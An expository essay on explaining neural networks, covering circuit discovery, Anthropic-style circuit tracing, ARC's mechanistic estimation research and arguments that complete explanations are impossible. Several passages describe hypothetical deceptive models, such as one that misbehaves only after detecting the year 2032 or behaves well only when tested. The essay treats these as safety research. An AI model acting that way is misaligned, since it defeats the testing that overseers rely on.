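If a map's axes are rotated by 20 degrees, each new coordinate mixes a town's distance east with its distance north, but rotating the axes back recovers both distances. A trained network may likewise store its variables along rotated axes, so that every unit holds a bit of each variable. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method that automatically searches for a suitable rotation, using interchange interventions to judge each candidate. Allowing more complicated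 transformations makes a match easier to find, which matters for whether a network has only one mechanism.

### Finding and testing a circuit

Causal abstraction requires a hypothesis about the algorithm. Researchers studying a language model often have none, so they start by looking for the circuit behind one behaviour. They score each component by its influence on that behaviour, keep the highest-scoring ones, and test the result. Ablation replaces a component's value with a constant, such as zero or its average value. Patching replaces it with the component's value on another input, which is an interchange intervention.

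A circuit should be sufficient, meaning that the behaviour persists when researchers ablate everything else. Ideally it is also necessary, meaning that ablating the circuit removes the behaviour. For example, suppose the behaviour is "network B approves applicants with an income and no debt". Unit u is sufficient, because these applicants are still approved when we set v to 0. But u is only partly necessary, because if we set u to 0 instead, the network rejects those without a guarantor but still approves those with one, through v. Someone who ran only the first test would miss this backup route.

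An intervention can also mislead by putting the network into a state that never normally occurs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore requires that a faithful attribution predict the effects of interventions, and that training has prepared the model for the states those interventions create. If a model was not trained on inputs with hidden words, hiding words may reveal more about how it handles unfamiliar inputs than about its usual mechanism.

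Researchers have begun to standardise these tests. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports results on MIB, a benchmark of 12 task-model pairs, with models ranging from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. One task is to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to", where the answer is "Mary". The test intervenes on everything outside the proposed circuit and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. This measures the circuit's sufficiency for that task, but a circuit can pass without anyone knowing what its parts compute.

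### A circuit that researchers rebuilt by hand

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of a probably faithful explanation is of a network that learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Kästner and Crook describe a circuit that Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues found in InceptionV1, a larger network that classifies photographs. The circuit detects curves and has about 50,000 parameters in the network's first five layers.

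For each neuron, the researchers first generated an image that activates it as strongly as possible. This let them sort neurons into families, such as those that respond to lines or to colour contrasts. They then found neurons that seemed to respond to curves and traced their connections back to the input. The earliest layers detect small striped patches. Later neurons combine these into rough lines, then into lines and early curves, and finally into full curves.

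To check whether the neurons had instead learned to recognise a few particular curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial curves. The neurons' responses did not depend on colour or on whether the shape was filled in. The researchers also used their explanation to set every weight of a new network by hand. Its curve detectors responded to images much as the originals did.

Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, one that the explanation would probably have failed if it were false. The explanation is also "runnable" in about the most literal sense. But the match was close rather than exact, and the circuit covers one early step in a network that eventually recognises whole objects.

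### What researchers recover from language models

Language models are harder to explain because many of their useful internal variables, or features, are spread over many neurons. Circuits made of neurons can then become too large to study. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored replacing one type of layer in the model with a transcoder, which is wider than the layer it imitates but has only a few units active at any time. These units are often easier to interpret.

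*Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in 2025, applies a version of this idea to an 18-layer language model. The researchers trained substitutes for all the layers of this type and put them in place of the originals to form a "replacement model". For a given prompt, they then drew a graph of how the active features affect each other and the next word. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives the formula for each arrow:

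contribution = activation of the source feature × weight of its connection to the target

For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1 to its target. This multiplication works because the method holds fixed the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on the others. The graph therefore doesn't explain why the model attended to particular words.

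According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on Anthropic's work, the best replacement model picked the same most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) as the original on 50% of prompts. So even its behavioural faithfulness is limited. PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the page for an open-source version of the method, lists "error nodes" among the parts of each graph. These stand for whatever the substitutes fail to reproduce. They help account for the output on a given prompt without explaining it, so a graph that depends heavily on them is a poor explanation.

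A graph can also describe the replacement model correctly but not the original. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in the image generator FLUX.1, checks for this by ablating features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. The agreement was comparable to an earlier result for a language model, but the test used 86 targets from the paper's own case studies rather than a random sample.

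Other researchers are automating the reading of the graphs. *ADAG* (2026) describes a system that traces a circuit of neurons, groups those with similar roles, and writes a plain-language description of each group. The descriptions save a lot of labour but are less precise than the graph, so someone still has to test whether they predict the effects of interventions.

Another approach is to train models that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers trained language models in which most weights are zero. Their circuits for a set of simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predict text about equally well. When the researchers ablated only the circuit for a task, a tiny fraction of the network, performance on that task collapsed. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*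 (2026) finds that a substantial share of the remaining weights have their own explanations, which is not true of the ordinary models people use.

The evidence for mechanistic explanation is strongest for small networks, early layers and simple tasks. Researchers have partially explained some behaviours of large language models, but nobody has a runnable explanation of a whole model.

### Are neural networks mechanisms?

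In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) borrow a definition of mechanism from the philosophy of science: a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces some phenomenon. For example, the heart's chambers and valves work together to pump blood. Mechanistic explanations are valuable in medicine and biology in large part because they show where to intervene.

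Neural networks seem to fit this definition. In the curve circuit, the entities are neurons and the activities are how they excite and suppress each other. Rabiza applies the definition this way in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, but concedes that it may be unclear how a piece of mathematics can be an "entity" with causal powers. Rabiza therefore assumes that neurons are abstract descriptions of physical hardware. The problem seems harmless in practice, since setting h to 0 in network A changes the decision in the same way whichever chip runs the program.

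A more serious objection is that networks may not have parts with separate functions. If every function is spread over every neuron, taking the network apart will not explain it. Kästner and Crook reply that a part need not be a neuron or a layer and can itself be spread out. The network that compared shapes supports their reply, because researchers found its variables after rotating the layer. But this shows only that some networks can be decomposed this way. Kästner and Crook accept that networks are decomposable to different degrees, and that researchers can only find out how far a network can be decomposed by trying it.

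Critics also point to scale. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, and nobody can inspect them one by one. Kästner and Crook answer that the same patterns recur many times, as with curve detectors that differ only in the angle of the curve they detect, so there are far fewer things to understand than parameters. Another complaint is that neuroscientists still can't explain the brain after decades of similar work. Kästner and Crook reply that researchers have complete access to a network and can run any experiment on it. Researchers can also train networks that are easier to study, as they have since done with sparse models.

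Some philosophers of neuroscience doubt that causal explanations need mechanisms. In their view, it may be enough to know which changes would alter the outcome, without knowing how the parts fit together. Williams and colleagues note that this criticism may also apply to neural networks, although much depends on how broadly one defines "mechanism". On a narrow definition, causal abstraction might support the critics' view, since it tests only whether interventions have the predicted effects.

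Williams and colleagues also warn against treating behaviour and mechanism as competing subjects of study. Unexpected mistakes are often the first clue to which algorithm a network uses, and a component's role can be understood only through its effect on the network's behaviour. Interchange intervention accuracy, for example, tests a claim about mechanism by comparing outputs.

### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

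A network could have a mechanism that no person can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that a network relies on but nobody could translate into human terms. Mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if such concepts are rare or unimportant, an assumption they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form of the principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence like a neural network that generalises, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it.

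The principle allows people and networks to think differently. People may have to learn new concepts, and they may use notes, tools and plenty of time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the explanation should be fairly short, and that its length should grow more slowly than the number of parameters. They compare the principle to universal computation. Given enough time and memory, any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can. Perhaps any sufficiently capable mind can likewise understand any explanation that another can.

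Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the principle is true. They restrict it to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class" and leave defining this class to future work. The universality of computers is a theorem about precisely defined machines, so the comparison with computers is only suggestive until the class is defined.

Kästner and Crook are also optimistic. They point out that scientists routinely invent concepts for unfamiliar things, and that the researchers who studied InceptionV1 did so too. Successes like the curve detectors support the principle, but less than they seem to, because researchers publish the circuits they managed to understand. The parts of a network that nobody has explained may become clear with more work, or they may be too alien for people to understand.

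If the principle is false, a network could still have an exact mechanistic explanation that runs on a computer and passes every intervention test. No person would understand it, but another program might be able to use it.

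## Explanations written for an algorithm, not for a person

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, wants to write explanations for such a program. Its researchers expect neural networks to contain structure far too complicated for any person to understand in full, so they don't ask for explanations that a person could read. ARC's 2025 essay *Competing with sampling* describes an explanation as a text in some formal language, which may be as long and as opaque as the network. An algorithm uses this text to deduce how the network behaves on average. The accuracy of the algorithm's estimates is a clear measure of the explanation's success, though some people would refuse to call such a text an explanation.

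### What random tests miss

The usual way to learn a model's average behaviour is to run it on many random inputs, but this works badly for rare disasters. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its bad behaviour may be too rare to appear in any test and then become common when circumstances change.

Knowing how a system is built can help enormously here. Imagine a program that outputs 1 if a model's answer is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. *Competing with sampling* supposes that this program outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold, and that each condition holds for one input in a million, independently of the others. The probability of a catastrophe is then

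10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Someone who could only run the model would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see one catastrophe, but someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately from about a million samples, or 3 million in total.

The accuracy of this estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher. An explanation therefore has to cover how the parts of a network interact as well as what each part does.

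The loan model is a small example of how an explanation can correct an estimate. Suppose again that each of the three features is equally likely to be yes or no. In the short formula, income is "yes" with probability 1/2 and "no debt OR guarantor" is true with probability 3/4. Multiplying these gives the correct approval rate, 3/8.

In the expanded formula, each bracket is true with probability 1/4. An algorithm that treats the brackets as independent estimates the approval rate as 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16 = 7/16, which is too high, because both brackets depend on the same income. If an explanation includes this dependence, the algorithm can consider applicants with and without an income separately, without running the model on any of them. The approval rate is 0 without an income and 3/4 with one, so the average is 3/8.

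The two programs make identical decisions, but only one needs the correction. ARC's explanations are therefore about a model's mechanism, even though their purpose is to predict its outputs.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC compares its estimates with random sampling. If we average a model's output over N random inputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. To reduce this error to ε² times the variance, we need 1/ε² runs. A tolerance of ε = 0.01, for example, takes 10,000 runs.

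The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that deduction can always do at least as well. Let M be a network design, θ its weights, and M_θ(c, x) its output on an input with two random parts, c and x. The principle holds that for every M there is an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

1. Time(G) ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × Time(M_θ)
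2. E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]
3. G is "mechanistic".

Here E_c and E_x are averages over c and x, and Var_x is the variance over x. The estimator receives the weights, an explanation, a context c and a tolerance, and deduces the network's average output in that context. Averaged over random contexts, its squared error is no larger than that of sampling, and the estimator takes no longer than sampling, apart from a constant factor.

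ARC's first version had no contexts, and it failed because the explanation could contain the answer. For the loan model, π could be the number 3/8, and G could copy it out. The result would be fast and exact, but π would not describe any structure.

Contexts prevent an explanation from simply listing the answers. Suppose the context c is an applicant's answers to the first 100 of the 300 yes/no questions in the lender's network. The estimator must then give the approval rate for applicants with those 100 answers. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible contexts, so no explanation of the permitted length can list all the rates. ARC asks only for accuracy on average over contexts because, for some network designs, a context could encode an arbitrary program, and π cannot contain advice about every program in advance.

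The principle is limited to matching sampling because some facts about a network have no deeper reason. ARC describes a circuit with 100 input bits whose output depends on only the first ten. By chance, the output is 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those bits. A good explanation identifies the ten bits, and the estimator then has to try the combinations. With time for only 512 of them, it does only slightly better than sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

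ARC bases its belief in the principle on what its researchers call the no-coincidence principle: if a computation behaves in a way that would be extremely unlikely according to a simple calculation, there is some structural reason for it. Mathematicians often reason like this. For example, they expect there to be infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, because otherwise some pattern in the primes would have to prevent such pairs beyond a certain point.

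### What does "mechanistic" mean?

Without the third condition, the principle would be trivial, because random sampling meets the other two. The principle's substance therefore depends entirely on what "mechanistic" means. ARC has not formally defined the word, so nobody can yet prove or refute the principle in full generality.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 Alignment Research Center essay giving one researcher's view, is the fullest informal account. A mechanistic estimator must never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles the behaviour it has examined. This applies to the whole network, each of its parts, and anything else the estimator constructs from them.

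The essay's example is to estimate an average score for the numbers below 2³⁰, roughly a billion. A number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find that 600 score +1 and 400 score −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 200/1,000 = 0.2. A mechanistic estimator might start by assuming that the two scores are equally common and that each number's score is independent of the others. Under those assumptions, the unchecked numbers still have an expected score of zero, so its estimate is 200/2³⁰, or about 0.0000002.

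This looks unreasonable, since 600 out of 1,000 would be strong evidence that the starting assumption was wrong. ARC replies that such an imbalance would have a reason, and that the estimator should change its estimate when it is given an explanation containing that reason. The strictness makes more sense for a model that may have learned to behave well only when someone is testing it, because good behaviour on a thousand tests is then poor evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time.

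Mechanistic estimators may use random numbers to choose what to examine. But the estimator in the three-condition example is only partly mechanistic, because it deduces that the probabilities multiply but estimates each one by sampling. *Competing with sampling* notes that an estimator could do even better by understanding the structure of the conditions.

### Finding the explanation during training

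The principle as stated is only that a good explanation exists, which doesn't help someone who can't find it. The Alignment Research Center's earlier essay *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* already identified finding explanations as the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk.

ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". Training depends on random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Call these choices s. A training algorithm T turns s into weights, θ = T(s). The conjecture is that for every T there is an explaining algorithm E that turns the same s into an explanation, π = E(s), with

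Time(E) ≤ constant × Time(T)

The estimator must then match sampling on average over both s and c. Informally, E tracks training and adds to the explanation whenever training adds structure to the weights. If explaining took as long as training, it would double the computation required, an increase ARC considers small relative to the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe.

There is good reason to watch a network's training as well as study the finished network. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. *A Mike's-Eye View* concludes that analysing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case, but that an observer could record each piece of structure as it appeared during training.

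Nobody knows what these explanations would look like. One idea is that they are compressed descriptions of the network. AlphaZero learned chess and Go only by playing against itself, so the rules of the game, the learning algorithm and a list of random numbers completely determine its weights. That description is short, but computing the weights from it takes a whole training run. *A Mike's-Eye View* suggests that an explanation might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

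ARC intends its explanations to be executable and findable, but does not require them to be checkable. In the "train and explain" version, a proof about the explaining algorithm guarantees accuracy, so the estimator doesn't have to verify each explanation.

Checking an explanation may also be impossible in a reasonable amount of time. Suppose a training algorithm tries a huge number of random networks and keeps one whose average output is extreme by chance. The explaining algorithm can record that this happened, but the record may have no short proof that the estimator could check. ARC calculates that a version with checkable explanations would have to allow the estimator more time by a factor of the length of θ, which is roughly a billion times longer for a network with a billion weights.

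The drawback is that an explanation is of little use to someone who doesn't know how it was produced. An auditor who received a finished network and an explanation from its developer could not tell whether a claim such as "these three conditions are independent" was true, and would have to trust that the developer had run the explaining algorithm honestly during training.

### A result for random networks

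ARC's clearest success so far is a theorem from May 2026, published in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The theorem is about multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network in which each unit takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs and applies a function such as max(0, x). The network's width, n, is the number of units in a layer. The weights are random, as they are before training, and so are the inputs, with both following the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network from its weights, without running it.

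The method, cumulant propagation, tracks a statistical summary of all possible inputs through the network, using numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones describe how much each value varies and how pairs of values vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution is from one.

For example, a single unit might multiply two inputs by 3 and 4, add the results, and apply max(0, x) to the sum. If the inputs are independent Gaussians with average 0 and variance 1, the sum is a Gaussian with average 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. For a Gaussian with average 0 and standard deviation σ, the average after applying max(0, x) is σ/√(2π), which is about 1.99 here. Estimating this average by sampling would take roughly 85,000 runs to get a typical error of 0.01.

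Deeper layers are harder because a unit's output is exactly 0 half of the time, so it is no longer Gaussian. Each unit in the next layer adds up many such outputs, and the sum is close to Gaussian again, especially in a wide network. The higher-order cumulants describe the remaining difference. At each layer, the algorithm updates all cumulants up to some order K, using an exact rule for weighted sums and a polynomial approximation of max(0, x). After the last layer, it reads off the average. For wide networks, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, so a larger K improves accuracy but requires more computation.

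For a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², because each of the 1/ε² runs uses about n² weights per layer. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm achieves the same order of error in time proportional to n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n, the width. The proof covers networks that use polynomials instead of max(0, x), and the speed-up applies when the tolerance is small enough.

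The researchers also tested the method on networks that use max(0, x), with a width of 256. They compared the results with nearly exact answers obtained from about 17 billion samples. With four hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the best algorithms beat sampling across computing budgets spanning a factor of ten million, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth as much computation. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold. With eight, the algorithms did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

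The results for rare events matter more for safety. In one test, the algorithm had to estimate how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using the compute needed for 5,695 sample runs. Sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about one in 5,695. The algorithm's relative error stayed below 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised the code. Better optimisation should fix this. The algorithms' reliance on random weights is a more serious limit, because training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and the algorithms wouldn't identify which ones to track.

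The explanation π in the theorem is also empty, because random weights have no structure to point out. The result therefore supports the idea that deduction can beat sampling, but it doesn't test whether explanations can describe what a network has learned. ARC compares the theorem to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update the explanation after each training step, which ARC expects to be much harder.

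Progress on that step is limited. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported partial results for a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the final weights. The explanation is a set of coefficients for a polynomial that approximates the network. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes how ARC matched sampling on other random problems, but these have no learned structure either. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case of turning structure into advice for an estimator, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

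Even random networks remain difficult when they are deep. In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a contest to improve on the algorithms, and ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promised at least $100,000 in prizes. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, by a contestant using the name skibidi toilet (2026), describes an August entry for networks of depth 32. The entry uses cubature, which estimates a function's average from its values at carefully chosen points. The score depends only on accuracy and the amount of computation used, so an entry can do well without being mechanistic in ARC's sense.

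### Which facts need an explanation?

David Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) until January 2025 and left because of doubts about its plans. Matolcsi then wrote a series of critical posts, which ARC's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends.

One objection is that some of what a model does has no explanation inside the model. GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama". The reasons lie in American history, so an explanation of GPT-2 has to accept the pairing as a brute fact about its training data. But if brute facts are allowed, someone could also count "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as a brute fact. A model that only pretended to behave well would fit that description, and detecting such models is the point of ARC's work. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which brute facts to allow.

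Another objection is that an explaining algorithm could put its effort into the wrong facts. At the time, ARC planned to reward the algorithm for explaining as much as possible within a computing budget. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects the two. Gravity would explain both facts, so the algorithm might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's physics before it reached the facts that would reveal a deceptive model. We cannot simply limit the algorithm to explaining what the model itself understands, because nobody has a precise definition of that.

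Matolcsi also doubts the no-coincidence principle, citing the Hadamard conjecture. According to the conjecture, for every multiple of four there is a square grid of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. When Matolcsi wrote, mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true, but ARC's researchers had found no simple reason why it should be. They had to believe either that it was false or that everyone had missed the reason.

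The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replied in 2026 in the comments on Matolcsi's post. The commenter, who mentions having returned to ARC, is almost certainly its founder, Paul Christiano. He came back that year, and ARC lists him as its executive director.

Christiano concedes that the worry about brute facts was serious for ARC's older plan, which might have accepted "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a brute fact. The new plan allows no brute facts about computation. For a chess program playing a known opponent, ARC should be able to deduce how much losing the queen lowers the program's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing out a batch of games. The plan allows brute facts only about data from the outside world, and ARC prefers the simplest ones that will do. "Obama follows Barack" is simple enough, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself,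 so no sensible learning method would adopt it as a basic fact about the data.

The reply to the second objection is that the explaining algorithm no longer has to choose what to explain. It produces one explanation, about as long as the network, that covers all the structure the network learned. The explanation leaves out unimportant details without structure, which the estimator works out when a question requires them. The estimator gets more accurate the longer it runs. Christiano accepts that there is still a choice of which facts about the data to include, and proposes including those needed to predict the model's performance in training.

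*A Mike's-Eye View* adds a reason for treating data and models differently. We can't deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, so we have to count. Counting is safe because, barring deliberate tampering, nothing has optimised the world's data to fool us. Training, however, has optimised the model to look good, so its behaviour in tests deserves less trust. The essay also notes that ARC has spent very little time on real data.

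The reply answers Matolcsi's question about where to draw the line, but it commits ARC to a much stronger claim. ARC must now explain everything a network computes, and its proofs so far concern untrained networks. Matolcsi put the chance that the full plan would work at about zero, while Christiano puts the chance of success before AI makes ARC's researchers redundant at around 10%.

Matolcsi and Christiano largely agree on what would count as progress. Some networks learn purely mathematical tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list, which involve no facts about the outside world that need explaining. Matolcsi would be extremely impressed by one method that could explain several such networks trained on different tasks. Christiano regards these as the cases where ARC could not blame a failure on brute facts.

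## The case that complete explanations are impossible

A neural network's weights and code are already a complete explanation of it, so critics have to argue that people need some further property that no complete explanation has. Their weakest arguments are that no algorithm can determine whether an explanation is true, but their arguments about length are harder to answer.

### Rice's theorem

In 1951, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it has a given property, if that property depends only on the program's behaviour and some programs have it while others lack it. This result is known as Rice's theorem.

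The proof shows that such an algorithm would solve Turing's problem of whether a program ever stops. An auditor with a perfect checker for the claim "this loan program never approves anyone without an income" could test whether any program P stops by writing a loan program that first runs P and then approves everybody. If P runs forever, the loan program never approves anyone and the claim is true, but if P stops, the claim is false. The checker's answer would therefore reveal whether P stops, which no algorithm can determine for every program.

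A complete explanation makes claims about a model's behaviour, so Rice's theorem seems to rule out checking those claims. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses the theorem to argue that no algorithm can certify the safety of every AI system that can run arbitrary programs.

### Decisions without a proof

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) uses a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that some AI decisions have no explanation. Gödel showed that if a consistent set of axioms covers basic arithmetic and a program could list them, some true statements about whole numbers can't be proved from those axioms. Yampolskiy pairs an AI's decisions with mathematical conjectures and explanations with proofs, so a decision paired with a true but unprovable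 conjecture would have no explanation. Yampolskiy concedes that the pairing may not preserve what the decisions are about.

The argument is most convincing for an AI that answers mathematical questions. Someone might ask it whether a certain program runs forever, and it might answer "yes". The answer could be true even though nobody can prove it from the usual axioms, in which case nobody could explain why it is right.

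We could still explain why the AI gave that answer. The network multiplied and added certain numbers, and a record of these steps proves that it outputs "yes" to this question. Yampolskiy's example of an ideal explanation is a chess program that justifies sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. That proves the move was good, but the program may have chosen it for another reason. Gödel's theorem limits our ability to justify outputs, which is different from describing how a system produced them.

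### Every fixed network is finite

Rice's theorem is about programs that may run forever. A neural network that reads inputs of limited length always stops after a limited number of steps and has only finitely many possible inputs. An algorithm can therefore run the network on every input, record the outputs in a table, and check any claim that a program could test using that table.

This is possible only in principle. A language model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000^1,000 possible inputs, or about 10^4,700, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

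Undecidability doesn't rule out checking a fixed network, but the check may still take far too long. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that checking a network's behaviour over all inputs is NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method is fast in every case. The paper adds that such results don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

### Where undecidability does apply

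An AI agent that can write and run programs, and save as many notes as it needs, can do whatever a general-purpose computer can. If it had unlimited memory and time, Rice's theorem would imply that no algorithm can check the claim "this agent never deletes a customer's files" for every such agent.

The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving the claim about one particular agent, especially if its designers made this easy. For example, they could put the agent behind software that refuses every command to delete a file. Similarly, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, and recommends building systems with guarantees from the start.

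Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting AI to finite machines that always stop doesn't solve the problem. An algorithm can check one fixed finite system, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide in general whether a property holds in every finite system. This matters for an AI that rewrites its own code, since its designers may not know what it will become. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that, for certain kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can always predict whether a safety property will still hold after the next change.

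These results limit guarantees about future systems. An explanation of today's system only has to be true of that system, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm could in principle check a fixed finite system. But someone would need to produce and check a new explanation after each change.

### Explanations that are shorter than the model

Even if we could check a complete explanation, it might be too long to read. Yampolskiy gives the example of a mortgage model that considers 100 facts about each applicant. A report listing every fact and its weight would be accurate but too long to be useful. If the report gave only the two most important facts, people could read it, but it would be inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed to the decision.

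Yampolskiy supports this by pointing out that no lossless compression method can shorten every string of N bits, because there are 2^N such strings but only 2^N − 1 shorter ones. This proves that some strings are incompressible, but not that trained models are among them. It also doesn't rule out short, exact statements about single decisions. For example, "An income and no debt are enough for approval" is completely accurate, although it leaves out most of what the loan model does.

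Rao makes the argument more precise by measuring the complexity of the particular model. For Rao, a function g that approximates the model f is interpretable if its Kolmogorov complexity, K(g), is at most some limit k, which represents how much complexity people can handle. Two quantities then describe how explainable the model is:

ε(k) = the smallest possible error of an explanation with K(g) ≤ k

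κ(δ) = the smallest k that allows an error of at most δ

The error can be either the largest disagreement between g and f on any input or the average disagreement over the inputs that occur in practice. For the largest disagreement, Rao proves that

κ(0) = K(f)

An explanation without errors can't be simpler than the model. If an explanation g gives the same output as the model f for every input, then g and f are the same function, so any program for g is also a program for f. The shortest program for g therefore can't be shorter than the shortest program for f.

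The theorem is correct, but K(f) may be much smaller than the file of weights. A network with a billion weights that has learned only to add two numbers computes a function with a tiny Kolmogorov complexity. Since there is no general method for showing that a function has no shorter program, we usually can't use the theorem to show that a particular network lacks a short, complete explanation.

The theorem also proves only that a simpler explanation must be wrong at least once, not how often. The rule "approve anyone with an income" is simpler than the loan formula and is wrong about one applicant in eight. If a lender asks 300 yes/no questions, a simpler explanation might be wrong about only one of the 2 × 10^90 possible applicants.

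For some functions, short explanations must be wrong on many inputs. Rao considers tables that randomly assign 0 or 1 to each string of n bits, and claims that for nearly every such table, any explanation even slightly shorter than the table is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This claim is too strong, because an explanation that copies 60% of the table and outputs 0 for everything else would be wrong on only about 20% of inputs. But Rao's proof does work for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length.

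A function with no pattern can't have an explanation that is both very short and mostly right. Networks that do well on new inputs must have learned some pattern, so this limit doesn't apply to them.

### Inputs that never occur

A counterexample disproves Rao's further claim that any explanation simpler than the model must have an average error above zero, even when some inputs never occur.

Suppose a model reads 21 yes/no answers, and everyone answers "yes" to the first question. The model outputs 0 whenever the first answer is "yes". If the first answer is "no", it looks up the other 20 answers in a random table with 2^20 entries, or about a million. The model's Kolmogorov complexity is about a million bits, but the explanation "the output is always 0" is very short and has an average error of zero.

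In the proof, Rao constructs a simpler model that matches the original on the inputs that occur. Rao then argues that describing the simpler model and correcting its outputs for all other inputs would give an impossibly short description of the original. In the example, however, the corrections are the whole random table, so the description is about a million bits long and there is no contradiction.

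For average error, the real limit is the complexity of the simplest function that matches the model on the inputs that occur. This could make a big difference for language models, because almost all of the 10^4,700 possible inputs are gibberish that nobody will type.

However, "never occurs" is a prediction. If someone answered "no" to the first question, the short explanation would be wrong about half the time. An attacker might search for such inputs. The model from ARC's example, which behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032, would also look simple to anyone who considered only inputs from before then.

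### More inputs, longer explanations

Rao next estimates how the length of an explanation grows with the number of inputs, d. The result covers models whose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and whose output changes by at most L times the distance that the input moves. To explain such a model to within an error of δ, we can divide the space of inputs into small cubes and list the model's output at the centre of each. Along each side, we need at least

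L√d / (2δ)

cubes. If L = 1 and δ = 0.1, one input requires 5 cubes, two inputs require 64, and ten inputs require about a trillion.

This calculation shows that a list of a trillion outputs would be enough, but a much shorter explanation may exist. For example, the average of ten inputs is a model of this type, and a one-line program computes it exactly. Rao also states that explanations of limited length must have a certain minimum error for every model of this type, but the average is a counterexample to that too.

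Some models of this type need explanations whose length grows exponentially with the number of inputs, because there are more models than short programs to explain them. Rao's argument does not show that trained networks are among these models.

Two of Rao's other observations are more encouraging. First, the growth depends on how the data vary in practice. If a model has 1,000 inputs but the data vary in only about ten independent ways, the exponent is about 10 instead of 1,000. Second, a model can be very easy to explain near a single input. Within a distance of δ/L of that input, the output changes by at most δ, so one number is a good enough explanation.

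### Can regulators demand full explanations?

Rao concludes that no regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error all at once. Rao argues that the error stops being negligible as models become much more complex than people can handle.

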